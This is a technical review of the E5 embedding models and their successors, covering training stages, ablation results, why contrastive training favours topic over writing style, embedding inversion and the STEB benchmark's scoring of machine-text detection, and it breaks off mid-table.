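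The last two rows show that having more negatives is not enough. Pre-batch negatives are passage vectors saved from earlier batches. MoCo keeps a long queue of vectors from a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the main one. Both methods supply many negatives with little memory, but most of the vectors come from older versions of the weights. This could matter a lot at a temperature of 0.01, because if a stored vector's cosine is off by 0.02, the negative's weight in the loss changes by a factor of e², or about 7. Wang and colleagues note that MoCo is sensitive to the temperature and might do better with more tuning.

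They also tried starting from RoBERTa, the usual base for trained detectors of machine text, and it did worse than BERT on most of the search datasets. *SimLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), written a few months earlier by several of the same researchers, had reported a similar pattern. RoBERTa scored 88.1 to BERT's 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but 33.1 to BERT's 33.7 on MS MARCO search. The paper suggests that BERT benefits from having learned to predict whether one sentence follows another, which RoBERTa's training left out. So an encoder that is better at classification after fine-tuning is not necessarily a better starting point for embeddings.

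### Supervised fine-tuning

In the second stage, Wang and colleagues trained the models for three passes over labelled data from three sources, using batches of 256 and a tenth of the earlier learning rate. MS MARCO and Natural Questions supplied search queries paired with relevant passages. The third source was natural language inference (NLI) data, in which people label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is performing music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage", while "The stage is empty" contradicts it.

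Most random negatives are easy, because a passage about reservoirs is obviously no answer to a question about guitars. In this stage each query also comes with seven hard negatives, wrong passages that resemble right ones. In the NLI data, the contradicting sentence is the hard negative, and six random sentences make up the number. For the two search datasets, Wang and colleagues reused hard negatives from *SimLM*, where the researchers had found them in steps:

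1. Train a search model with wrong passages that BM25, the older word-matching method, ranks highly.
2. Search the whole collection with that model and collect the wrong passages that it ranks highly.
3. Train a new search model with those passages as negatives.

The search datasets also come with a teacher. E5 embeds the query and the passage separately, so it can compute the vectors of a whole collection in advance, but it never sees the two texts side by side. A cross-encoder reads them together as one text and outputs a single score. This is more accurate but too slow for searching a large collection, since the model has to run again for every new combination of query and passage. Training E5 to reproduce the cross-encoder's judgments is called distillation. The loss becomes

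D + 0.2 × L

where L is the contrastive loss and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_E5)

The sum runs over the candidate passages, and D is 0 when E5 gives each one the same probability as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher gives the labelled passage 0.7 and a hard negative 0.3, perhaps because the negative is a partial answer that no one labelled, while E5 gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The contrastive loss is only 0.01, so it would barely change E5. But D is 0.78, so training will move E5's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Distillation thus corrects some of the harm from treating every unlabelled passage as wrong.

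The *SimLM* experiments show roughly how much each step contributes. They score models on MS MARCO by MRR@10, which is 100 if the right passage always comes first, 50 if it always comes second, and so on down to tenth place. The model scored 38.0 with negatives from BM25, 39.1 with negatives from its own searches, and 41.1 when distillation was added. The cross-encoder it learned from scored 43.7.

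### What each stage added

E5 was among the best embedding models of its time. Fine-tuning raised E5-base's average score on the 15 BEIR search datasets from 42.9 to 48.7, and E5-large's from 44.2 to 50.0. On MTEB, a collection of 56 English datasets covering seven kinds of task, E5-base averaged 60.4 and E5-large 61.4. The two leading models on the MTEB leaderboard in November 2022 scored 59.0 and 59.5, with 4.8 billion weights each, about 40 times as many as E5-base. By May 2023, the Hugging Face page recommended switching to E5-v2.

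The scores are still useful for separating the effects of the two stages, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT model that had never seen the web pairs. All four models here are base-size:

| Model | Web pairs | Labelled data | Classification | Clustering | Search | Sentence similarity | All 56 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | no | 61.7 | 30.1 | 10.6 | 54.4 | 38.3 |
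| E5-PT | yes | no | 67.9 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 69.5 | 55.6 |
| BERT-FT | no | yes | 68.7 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 79.2 | 55.2 |
| E5 | yes | yes | 72.6 | 42.1 | 48.7 | 81.0 | 60.4 |

Either stage alone raises BERT's overall average by about 17 points, and the two together raise it by 22, so BERT learns some of the same things from both. The gain in clustering, which mostly tests whether texts group by subject, comes from the web pairs. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the clustering score, mainly because scientific papers no longer grouped as well by field. Sentence similarity depends more on the labelled data.

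The search column somewhat overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because two of the 15 test datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, were also used for fine-tuning. On the other 13, E5-base's average rose from 44.5 to 48.3, and more than a third of that gain came from one collection of questions about COVID-19. On FEVER, where the task is to find evidence for or against a claim, the score fell from 63.4 to 58.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labelled data covered too few subjects.

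They also fine-tuned E5-base on different parts of the labelled data:

| Labelled data | Classification | Search | Sentence similarity | All 56 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 42.9 | 69.5 | 55.6 |
| MS MARCO and Natural Questions | 68.3 | 50.3 | 78.3 | 59.0 |
| NLI | 72.6 | 38.3 | 81.1 | 57.3 |
| All three | 72.6 | 48.7 | 81.0 | 60.4 |

(For all three, the paper prints a classification score of 73.1 in one place and 72.6 in another. Its results for the individual datasets average 72.6.)

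The classification column is the closest to detection, because it measures how well a linear classifier does with fixed vectors. The search data barely changed the classification score, and the whole gain came from the NLI data. The gain varied by task. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 88.0% at telling positive from negative Amazon reviews and from 67.4% to 74.1% at spotting toxic comments, but only from 82.9% to 83.3% at sorting bank customers' questions by subject.

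The hard negatives plausibly explain this. In pre-training, the encoder can usually pick the right passage out of random ones by subject alone, so the training does little to make it record whether a review is favourable. A hard negative that contradicts the right answer has the same subject, so the encoder has to record the meaning of the sentences to tell them apart. None of E5's hard negatives differed from the right answer only in who or what had written it, and none of the 12 classification datasets tests for authorship.

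## Later embedding models and whether weakly supervised pre-training is still needed

After 2022, the E5 researchers released Multilingual E5, which used almost four times as many web text pairs as E5, and E5-mistral, which used none. They reported that a large generative model gains almost nothing from these pairs. Most leading models since then have still started with a large pre-training stage on text pairs, but language models now write many of the pairs.

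### Multilingual E5

*Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the multilingual version of E5. The models come in the same three sizes as E5 but start from multilingual encoders, such as XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in hidden words in about 100 languages. The largest has 560 million weights, compared with 340 million for E5-large. Nearly all of the difference comes from the vocabulary, which has about 250,000 tokens, compared with BERT's 30,000.

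The training follows E5's two stages, first on about a billion web pairs and then on about 1.6 million labelled examples. Many of the pairs come from the same kinds of source as before, but the team also added sentences paired with their translations. A sentence and its translation share a meaning but few or no words, so the encoder can't rely on matching vocabulary.

Researchers who use E5 to detect machine-generated text outside English use the multilingual E5 models, and the choice of model matters. A later variant, multilingual-E5-large-instruct, takes a written instruction before each query. Unlike the plain versions, it was fine-tuned on data that include 500,000 examples written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

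### E5-mistral and synthetic pairs

Those 500,000 examples came from *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced E5-mistral. The model starts from Mistral-7B, a generative language model with 7 billion weights. In a generative model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only a vector at the end of the sequence can reflect the whole text, so E5-mistral uses the vector of an end marker instead of averaging the vectors of all the tokens.

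The team had GPT models write the synthetic examples in two steps:

1. Ask the model to brainstorm a list of tasks, such as finding documents that answer questions about children's nutrition.
2. For a search task from the list, ask for a query, a passage that answers it and a hard negative. The prompt also varies features such as length, difficulty and language.

In the paper's example, the query is how to use Microsoft Power BI for data analysis, the right passage is about Power BI, and the hard negative is about Excel. The full set has 150,000 different instructions and covers 93 languages. GPT-3.5 generated about a quarter of it, and GPT-4 generated the rest.

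Fine-tuning E5-mistral took fewer than 1,000 steps. The model averaged 63.1 on the 56 English MTEB datasets with synthetic examples alone and 66.6 with labelled datasets added, compared with 61.4 for E5-large. The labelled data raised the search score from 46.9 to 56.9 but the classification score only from 78.2 to 78.5. Synthetic examples alone were nearly sufficient for classification, which is the type of task closest to detection.

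### Testing whether the first stage is needed

The E5-mistral paper tested the need for contrastive pre-training directly, by fine-tuning two base models on the same data with and without it. For XLM-RoBERTa-large, the encoder behind the largest multilingual E5, pre-training raised the average search score by 8.2 points. For Mistral-7B, the effect was negligible. The paper concluded that generative training on a vast amount of text already gives a model good representations, which a little fine-tuning can turn into embeddings.

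The web pairs are clearly redundant for Mistral-7B, but why is less certain. The model is also about twelve times larger than XLM-RoBERTa-large, so its size may be the reason.

A later experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, describe three embedding models from Alibaba, all built on generative models. The smallest has 0.6 billion weights, about as many as XLM-RoBERTa-large, but its base model, like Mistral-7B, had extensive generative training. If that training were enough by itself, leaving out the first stage should cost little. These are its average scores on current versions of MTEB:

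| Training of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Multilingual | English |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| No synthetic data | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Both stages, without merging | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Full recipe | 64.3 | 70.7 |

Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The model without synthetic data scored 3.1 points lower than the full recipe on the multilingual benchmark and 5.1 points lower on the English one. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the first stage crucial, but these figures may overstate its effect. If the model without synthetic data also went without merging, it should be compared with the third row, which reduces the losses to 1.4 and 2.6 points. The full recipe also uses synthetic pairs in fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from removing them there.

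Even the smaller losses suggest that a model of this size still benefits from a first stage, despite its generative training, so size probably explains part of the Mistral-7B result. The paper reports this comparison only for the smallest model, so the comparison doesn't contradict the finding that a model with 7 billion weights doesn't need the first stage.

Alibaba's team could also specify the task, language and difficulty of each training pair, whereas E5's pairs came from whatever people had posted. A large model might gain from Alibaba's pairs even if it gains nothing from Reddit comments.

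### How the first stage changed

Zhang, Li and colleagues created about 150 million pairs for their first stage. For search, they took documents from the multilingual text used to train Qwen3 and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write a query for each. A retrieval program selected five characters who might be interested in the document. The language model chose one of them, a question type and a difficulty level, then wrote a query from that character's point of view. Other synthetic pairs covered translation, sentence similarity and classification.

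The second stage also used about 12 million of the synthetic pairs, along with 7 million labelled ones. The team selected these synthetic pairs by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7. Nussbaum and colleagues had found that a fixed cutoff worked worse than ranking for filtering web pairs, but a cutoff may do less harm when the aim is to pick a small, clean subset.

Qwen3-Embedding also changed the loss. Unlike E5, it ignores a negative whose similarity is more than 0.1 above the true partner's. If the partner has a cosine of 0.60 with the query and another passage has 0.75, the other passage is probably a good answer that nobody labelled, and the loss leaves it out. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) uses the same rule for a pair of very small encoders. Their first training stage uses weakly supervised pairs in many languages, and the paper cites E5's results for this.

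Some of E5's developers have returned to large-scale pre-training with Harrier, a family of models with 270 million, 0.6 billion and 27 billion weights that Microsoft announced in April 2026. Liang Wang, Xiaolong Huang and Furu Wei worked on Harrier as well as E5 and E5-mistral. The team pre-trained the models on more than 2 billion weakly supervised examples, over seven times E5's total, then fine-tuned them on more than 10 million examples. GPT-5 generated part of the data, and language models rewrote other examples where necessary. The team reports consistent gains from enlarging the datasets in both stages. It gives no figures for the first stage alone, so the announcement is weak evidence that a 27-billion-weight model needs weakly supervised pre-training.

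Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is still trained first on text pairs, about 300 billion tokens of them, but almost entirely by distillation from a larger model, Gemini Embedding 2 (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). It learns to reproduce the larger model's vectors by minimizing the squared distance between the two models' vectors for the same text, whereas E5's distillation copied a teacher's relative scores for the candidate passages.

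A second stage adds images, audio and video, and a final stage replaces distillation with a contrastive loss. To test the final stage, Vera and colleagues took an intermediate model that scored 52.27 on a benchmark of images, video and documents. Further distillation raised its score only to 52.28, while contrastive fine-tuning raised it to 55.46. They also report that the text-only first stage was important for the final quality on text, but give no figures.

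The final stage includes a penalty equal to the average squared cosine between different queries in a batch plus the same average for passages. This affects distance comparisons because it pushes the cosine between unrelated texts towards 0, far below E5's usual range.

### Where E5 stands in 2026

The current English version of MTEB has 41 tasks instead of 56 datasets, so its scores are not comparable with those in the original E5 paper. The strongest E5 model in recent comparisons is multilingual-E5-large-instruct. The table gives average scores on the second versions of the multilingual and English benchmarks, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, Microsoft and Vera and colleagues:

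| Model | Weights | Multilingual | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-E5-large-instruct | 0.6 billion | 63.2 | 65.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.27 billion for text | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 64.3 | 70.7 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 69.0 | – |
| Gemini Embedding | undisclosed | 68.4 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 billion | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| Harrier-27B | 27 billion | 74.3 | – |

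E5 is well behind the leading models, and not only because it is smaller. Harrier-0.6B has about as many weights and scores almost 6 points higher. E5 is still ahead of EmbeddingGemma 2 on the multilingual benchmark.

In English, Qwen3-Embedding-8B leads the E5 model by 16 points in search and 15 in classification, but by only 4 in sentence similarity. The classification lead may not carry over to detection, because the tasks involve sorting text by properties such as sentiment and subject, and developers can train models for them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists Amazon reviews, toxic comments and bank customers' questions among the datasets that developers use to train embedding models, and all three also appear in MTEB's classification tests.

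Training on a benchmark's own data also makes the top rankings harder to interpret. Harrier-27B ranked first on the multilingual leaderboard in April 2026. The leaderboard extract in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists its "zero-shot" figure as 78%, meaning its training data overlapped with about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, in fourth place, had a figure of 99%.

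Rankings also depend on how scores are combined, as *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) notes. On the multilingual benchmark, EmbeddingGemma 2 narrowly beats its predecessor (61.36 to 61.15) if every task counts equally, but loses (53.82 to 54.31) if every type of task does.

For search alone, the Nemotron models were among the leaders at the end of November 2026. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that a family of models with 8 billion and 1 billion weights achieved state-of-the-art results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark.

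Developers still build on E5 where newer models are untested. *Saidzoda-Tajik-E5-Large* (2026) adapts a 560-million-weight E5 model to search in Tajik. The paper found only one Tajik search task with reported results from the newer embedding models built on generative models.

### Machine-written training text and detection

Wang and colleagues collected most of E5's pairs before ChatGPT existed. If a classifier on fixed E5 vectors can recognise a chatbot's prose, it must be using features that E5 learned for other reasons, such as formality or sentence structure. That makes E5 useful for studying how much of the detection signal comes from ordinary variation in writing. With newer models, part of the signal could come from the machine text in their training data.

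Training an embedding model on more machine-generated text does not necessarily make it better at separating that text from human writing. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps identify the right passage, so the effect depends on how developers pair the texts.

In E5-mistral's synthetic search examples, a GPT model wrote the query, the right passage and the hard negative, so authorship can't help to tell those two passages apart. It could help with the other passages in the batch. If half of them came from human-written datasets, a model that recognised machine prose could rule those out for a synthetic query without considering their subject, and training would reward it for encoding authorship. The reward would disappear if every passage in the batch came from the same source.

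Qwen3-Embedding's synthetic search pairs could instead make its vectors reflect authorship less. Each pair matches a machine-written query with a document from an existing collection. The wrong documents come from similar collections, so machine authorship gives little help in picking the right one. The loss also pulls the query's vector towards that of a document with a different author. Queries are usually much shorter than the texts that detectors examine, so this may have little effect on the vectors of essays or articles.

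A model can also learn to separate human from machine text indirectly, through distillation. If Gemini Embedding 2's vectors separate the two, EmbeddingGemma 2 learns to copy that separation in its early training stages, whether or not it would have learned the same thing from its own training pairs. The final contrastive stage may then strengthen or weaken the separation.

These are predictions based on the training methods. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test whether Qwen3-Embedding separates human from machine text, and Microsoft's announcement reports no such test for Harrier. Comparing either model with E5 would not isolate the effect of synthetic data, because the models also differ in size, base model and loss. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same encoder on the same documents, one with human-written queries and the other with machine-written ones, and fit a linear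 classifier to each set of vectors.

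## Why matching pairs favours shared topic over writing style

The contrastive loss rewards encoding a feature only to the extent that it helps the model pick out a text's true partner from the batch. A feature helps if partners share it more often than random texts do, and it helps most when few random texts share it. Topic helps a lot because partners usually share a topic that few random texts have in common with them. Writing style usually helps little, because the two texts of a web pair often have different authors and purposes, while thousands of unrelated texts have much the same style.

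### What each feature is worth

Suppose every text has only two features. Its topic takes one of 1,000 equally likely values, and partners always have the same topic. Its style is formal or informal with equal probability, and partners have the same style 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random texts. The ideal score under InfoNCE is the log of how many times more likely two texts are to occur as a pair than by chance, so each feature contributes its own log ratio:

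- Topic: a text on the right topic is 1,000 times more likely among partners than among random texts, and ln 1000 = 6.91.
- Style: a matching style is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely and a mismatch 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times. The average over true pairs is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.02.

Each average is the most that its feature can reduce the loss, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum reduction from style is about 0.3% of that from topic.

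The batch also matters. The table gives the lowest average loss that a model could reach if it recorded nothing, topic alone, or both features:

| Batch size | Nothing | Topic | Topic and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 10.40 | 3.51 | 3.49 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 0.168 | 0.165 |

In the large batch, about 33 wrong passages share the query's topic, and style helps a little in telling the correct passage from them. In the small batch, the correct passage is usually the only one on its topic, so topic alone is usually enough to identify it, and the value of style falls from 0.02 to about 0.002.

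Real topics are much finer than 1,000 categories, so E5's large batches behave more like the small batch in the table. The consistency filter kept a pair only if at most one of a million random passages ranked above the true one. A batch with 32,767 random negatives would therefore contain a better match, by the filter model's ranking, no more than about 3% of the time.

Style would matter more in training if topic were less useful for finding the matching text. In *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, Merrick (2024) made topic somewhat less useful by sorting MS MARCO's search queries and passages into ten clusters by subject and filling each batch from one cluster. The training loss rose substantially because the clustered batches had fewer wrong passages on other subjects, which are easy to reject. Search quality on MS MARCO rose from 32.9 to 33.6 when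 the clusters were based on the passages. Merrick measured only search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors also recorded more style. Models that learn authorship go further by pairing texts by the same author on different subjects.

### A theorem about what pairs share

The toy example leaves style a small reward. Under stricter assumptions the reward is zero, according to a theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They had images in mind, where a program makes a pair by altering one picture in two ways. In their model, hidden variables generate each observation. Some of these, the content c, are always equal in the two members of a pair. The rest, the style s, may change:

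x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′)

The encoder g minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the squared distance between partners. H is the entropy of the vectors, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space. The two terms are close relatives of alignment and uniformity, so the theorem also bears on InfoNCE. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises the expression satisfies

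g(x) = h(c)

where h is an invertible function. The vector then holds all the information about the content, and nothing about style except what the content itself gives away.

If a coordinate depended on style, it would sometimes differ between partners and increase the first term. Recording style would bring no benefit in return, because content alone can already bring partners together and spread the vectors evenly. The toy example is different because it has only 1,000 topics, and once the model has used them all, even an unreliable clue such as style helps it tell texts apart. In the theorem, content is continuous, so it can always separate texts more finely.

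The proof needs several assumptions:

- Partners have exactly the same content.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair, and can move to any value near its old one.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and f is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The vector has as many coordinates as there are content variables.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution.

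Web text pairs fit these conditions badly. A title and its abstract don't have equal content, because the abstract contains far more, and words are discrete. Nobody knows how many content variables English prose has, and E5-base has 768 coordinates because BERT does. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder more coordinates than there were content variables, the spare ones encoded some style, since that helped to spread the vectors.

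Their simulations also show how style can remain predictable from an encoder's vectors when the main assumptions hold. They generated data with five content and five style variables, trained an encoder with InfoNCE, and tried to predict the variables from its vectors, measuring accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for none. R² for content was at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, it was at most 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended partly on content. In that case, even a vector containing only content would allow some prediction of style. Text probably behaves similarly, because a passage on tax law is likely to be formal and a passage on a football match less so.

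The second assumption matters most for E5. The theorem defines content as whatever the two texts in a pair always share, even if a reader wouldn't call it meaning. A stylistic feature that never changes within a pair therefore counts as content, and training favours keeping it.

### Source style as a shortcut

Web pairs do have such marks, since a Reddit post and its comment are both Reddit prose. *Towards General Text Embeddings with Multi-stage Contrastive Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the training data for GTE, an Alibaba model that closely follows E5. A poster predicts that any team with LeBron James will make the playoffs, and a commenter replies that an earlier remark was sarcastic. Both write casually and give opinions. In a batch that also contains abstracts and encyclopedia entries, the model can rule out many wrong passages by this shared register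 alone.

The two texts in a pair always come from the same source, so recognising the source helps a model match them. Suppose a batch mixes the seven categories of source in proportion to their pair counts in E5's collection, with scientific papers at their reduced weight. Recognising the source can then lower the loss by up to 1.6 nats, about 80 times as much as style does in the toy example. This is an upper limit because a model that has already recognised that a text is about reservoir optimisation gains little from also recognising that it is an abstract.

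In image experiments by von Kügelgen and colleagues, small crops of the same rendered scene could easily be matched by their shared background colour. An encoder trained on these crops recorded the colour almost perfectly, but a linear classifier using its vectors identified which of seven kinds of object was shown only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers also distorted the colours at random, colour no longer helped match the crops, and the classifier identified every object.

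For text, the usual remedy is to fill each batch from a single source. All the wrong passages for a Reddit post are then Reddit comments too, so recognising Reddit prose doesn't help the model find the right one. Li and colleagues adopted this rule for GTE to keep the model from relying on "task-specific shortcuts". They also sampled each dataset in proportion to the square root of its size, so a dataset 100 times larger than another supplies only ten times as many batches. Nussbaum and colleagues used single-source batches in both training stages of Nomic Embed for the same reason. *Ruri* (2024) used them for Japanese, and *Arctic-Embed 2.0* (2024) also treated each language within a source as a separate source.

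Single-source batches improved search among scientific papers in a test reported in *Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Single-source batches of about 4,000 pairs gave better results than mixed batches of about 16,000, and single-source batches of 16,000 did best. Texts from one source also tend to be closer in subject, which makes the negatives harder, so the result doesn't prove that mixed batches had taught the model to recognise sources. Merrick concedes that there is no conclusive theory of why the method works. None of these papers tested whether the vectors held less style afterwards.

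Wang and colleagues don't describe such a rule for E5, so its batches probably mixed sources. If so, training rewarded E5 more than GTE or Nomic Embed for encoding the differences between chatty forum posts, news reports and encyclopedia prose. Later models can inherit this effect if they start from E5's pre-trained weights, as the medium and large Arctic-Embed models do.

Vectors that record register could help or hurt a detector. Chatbot answers often read more like reference works than forum posts, so these vectors may separate them from human forum answers. But the vectors would then also group a human-written encyclopedia entry with the chatbot answers.

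### Why training need not erase style

Another reason E5 retains information about style is that it started from BERT, which was trained to predict missing words. The right word often depends on the style of the surrounding text. For example, "kids" fits one sentence and "children" another, even when the subject is the same. Contrastive training then adjusted BERT's weights, but its loss had no term that specifically removes style.

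E5-base and E5-large lose capitalisation before contrastive training begins, because they start from the uncased versions of BERT, which convert all text to lower case. Two texts that differ only in capitalisation get identical vectors, so a detector based on these vectors cannot use a writer's missing capitals as evidence.

For other features of style, the toy example shows how little the training has to remove. Texts with matching styles should get a score that is higher by ln 1.2 − ln 0.8 = 0.405 than texts with different styles. At E5's temperature of 0.01, that is a difference in cosine of only 0.004. Now suppose the encoder records style in a single coordinate, which is +a for formal texts and −a for informal ones. The coordinate adds a² to the cosine of two texts with the same style and subtracts a² when the styles differ, so

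2a² = 0.004, which gives a ≈ 0.045

In a vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates, a typical coordinate has size 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. The style coordinate is therefore slightly larger than a typical one, although it barely affects distances. A linear classifier could still use it to identify the style of every text.

A real encoder would spread style over many coordinates and mix it with other features, and its vectors would only approximate the ideal score. The calculation still shows that a feature can barely reduce the loss and barely affect cosine similarity, yet be easy for a trained classifier to find. If paired texts matched in style exactly as often as random texts do, the ideal style coordinate would shrink to zero, and training would slightly favour removing it.

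### Recovering the wording from a vector

Research on embedding inversion gives a more direct view of what vectors keep. In an inversion attack, someone who has a text's vector, but not the text, tries to reconstruct it. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early attacks recovered only an unordered collection of words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages with a method called Vec2Text:

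1. Train a language model to guess a text from its vector.
2. Embed the guess and compare its vector with the target.
3. Give both vectors, their difference and the guess to a second language model, which writes a corrected version.
4. Repeat, keeping the candidates whose vectors are closest to the target.

Vec2Text was tested on GTR-base, a search model that, like E5-base, was trained contrastively and produces 768 numbers per text. Its first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, considering several candidates in each, it recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word. For OpenAI's older model text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of that length.

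If these vectors held only meaning, an attacker would have to guess each passage's wording, and guessing would be unlikely to recover 92% of passages exactly. Even when the attack didn't recover the exact text, it often preserved the style. It recovered only 26% of doctors' notes exactly, as these are full of abbreviations and fragments, but its reconstructions generally matched the syntax of the originals.

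Morris and colleagues also added random noise to GTR-base vectors, and the results fit the calculation about small coordinates. At one noise level, search quality fell by only about 2%, while BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. Much of the information about exact wording evidently lies in fine differences that search hardly uses.

Newer embedding models also reveal wording, though the evidence is less clear. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried Vec2Text on instructions of 60 to 80 characters and on paraphrases of them written by a language model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 24.5% of the originals and 19.8% of the paraphrases, ignoring capitals. A paraphrase has nearly the same meaning as its original, so the attack seems to pick up differences in wording. But short instructions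 are partly predictable, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how much a language model could guess without the vectors. They also used only five rounds of correction, so their rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, present an attack that needs no training for each new embedding model, but they claim it recovers key semantic information, which is less informative about style.

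The inversion results are limited evidence about detection with E5, because none of these experiments tested inversion on E5, whose training pairs and loss differ from GTR's, and because recovery gets much harder as texts get longer. Vec2Text exactly recovered only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens from their text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, and an essay may have 500 tokens or more. But detection is easier than recovery because a classifier doesn't need the exact words. Habits that run through the whole essay, such as long sentences or formal connectives, affect many token vectors, so average pooling should preserve them better than a phrase that occurs once.

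### Machine origin in E5's training data

E5's training data and loss suggest that training pushed the model neither to encode machine origin nor to erase it, though no one has traced how training affected the model's treatment of machine text. Nearly all the pairs dated from before ChatGPT, so machine origin hardly varied among them. If one pair in a thousand consisted of two machine texts and the rest were human, recognising those pairs perfectly would lower the average loss by at most 0.008 nats, less than half the reduction from style in the toy example. With no machine text, the reduction would be zero. The loss also didn't penalise encoding the distinction, because a feature that never varies can't make paired texts less similar.

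Human writers also vary in the features that make chatbot prose recognisable, such as formality and hedging, and E5's training affected how its embeddings represent these features wherever they helped or hindered matching pairs. Among texts on the same subject, any separation between human and chatbot writing based on these features should show only weakly in the distances between embeddings, and should be much easier to detect with a trained classifier.

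## Whether human and machine text lie apart in E5's space without a trained classifier

A detector that only compares distances between E5 vectors can work only if machine texts lie closer to one another than to human texts. There is little reason to expect this, because E5's training is driven by topic. A benchmark of writing style tests it directly. Studies of search engines add indirect evidence, since an engine that consistently ranks machine text above human text with the same meaning must assign them different vectors.

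### A benchmark for style

Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, gathered 96 datasets in seven languages and ran 40 models on them. STEB stands for Style Text Embedding Benchmark. The models include semantic embeddings such as E5-v2, masked language models, generative models, simple word counts, and style embeddings, most of which learn to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. There are five kinds of task:

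- **Clustering.** A program sorts texts into groups by their vectors, and the groups should match labels such as genre or generator.
- **Pair classification.** Two texts should have a higher cosine if they share a label, such as an author.
- **Retrieval.** Given some texts by one author, the model has to find others by the same author.
- **Order alignment.** The model has to put texts in the same stylistic order as a reference set, for example informal before formal.
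- **Probing.** A linear classifier learns to predict features such as the number of verbs from fixed vectors.

Only probing involves a trained classifier. The other four use the vectors as they come.

In tests on human authors, E5's distances followed topic closely. In judging whether two passages had the same author, E5-large-v2 had an AUC of 0.885 on an easy set, where topic reveals the answer. On a hard set, where topic doesn't help, its AUC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. The best model on the hard set, a style embedding called CISR, reached only 0.656. In a harder version of order alignment, one extra text shares the topic of the others but not their style. E5-large-v2 was right 5.2% of the time, against 44.2% for the style embedding StyleDistance, which had the advantage of being trained on two of the eleven datasets.

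E5-large-v2 nevertheless had the highest overall score of the nine semantic embeddings, 41.8 out of 100. The leading style embedding, LUAR-CRUD, scored 50.8.

### How STEB scores detection

STEB's detection scores come entirely from clustering, by a method called k-means:

1. Choose as many centres as there are labels in the dataset.
2. Assign each text to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its texts, and repeat.

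A clustering program isn't given the human and machine labels. It finds whatever groups account for most of the distance between the vectors, so a small difference in style won't show up if the texts also differ in subject.

The V-measure then compares the groups with the true labels. It combines homogeneity, which is high when each group contains only one label, with completeness, which is high when all the texts with one label end up in the same group. The combination works out as

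V = 2 × I / (H_labels + H_groups)

where I is the mutual information between labels and groups (how much a text's group reveals about its label), and each H is the entropy, or how unpredictable the label or group is beforehand. STEB multiplies V by 100. A perfect match scores 100, but the scale is harsher than accuracy. With two equally common labels and two groups of equal size, it runs as follows:

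| Texts in the right group | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0 | 3 | 28 | 53 | 92 | 100 |

According to the appendix, the main detection score is based on 26 datasets with about 34,000 texts. Nearly all have one label for human text and a separate label for each generator, and none simply compares human with machine text. Ten come from a collection called MAGE and have 28 labels each. Another dataset divides texts into six kinds of collaboration between people and AI.

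The many labels make the scores hard to interpret. V-measure does not correct for chance, which matters more when there are many labels and few texts per label. By a rough calculation, random groups would score about 7 on the MAGE datasets and about 4 on average over all 26. The score also depends mostly on how well the embedding separates the generators from one another. An embedding that put every human text in one group and scattered the machine texts at random over the others would average only about 20, even though it separated human from machine text perfectly.

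### The detection scores

These are the results for E5 and a selection of the other models. The last column covers texts altered to avoid detection.

| Model | Type | Detection | Altered text |
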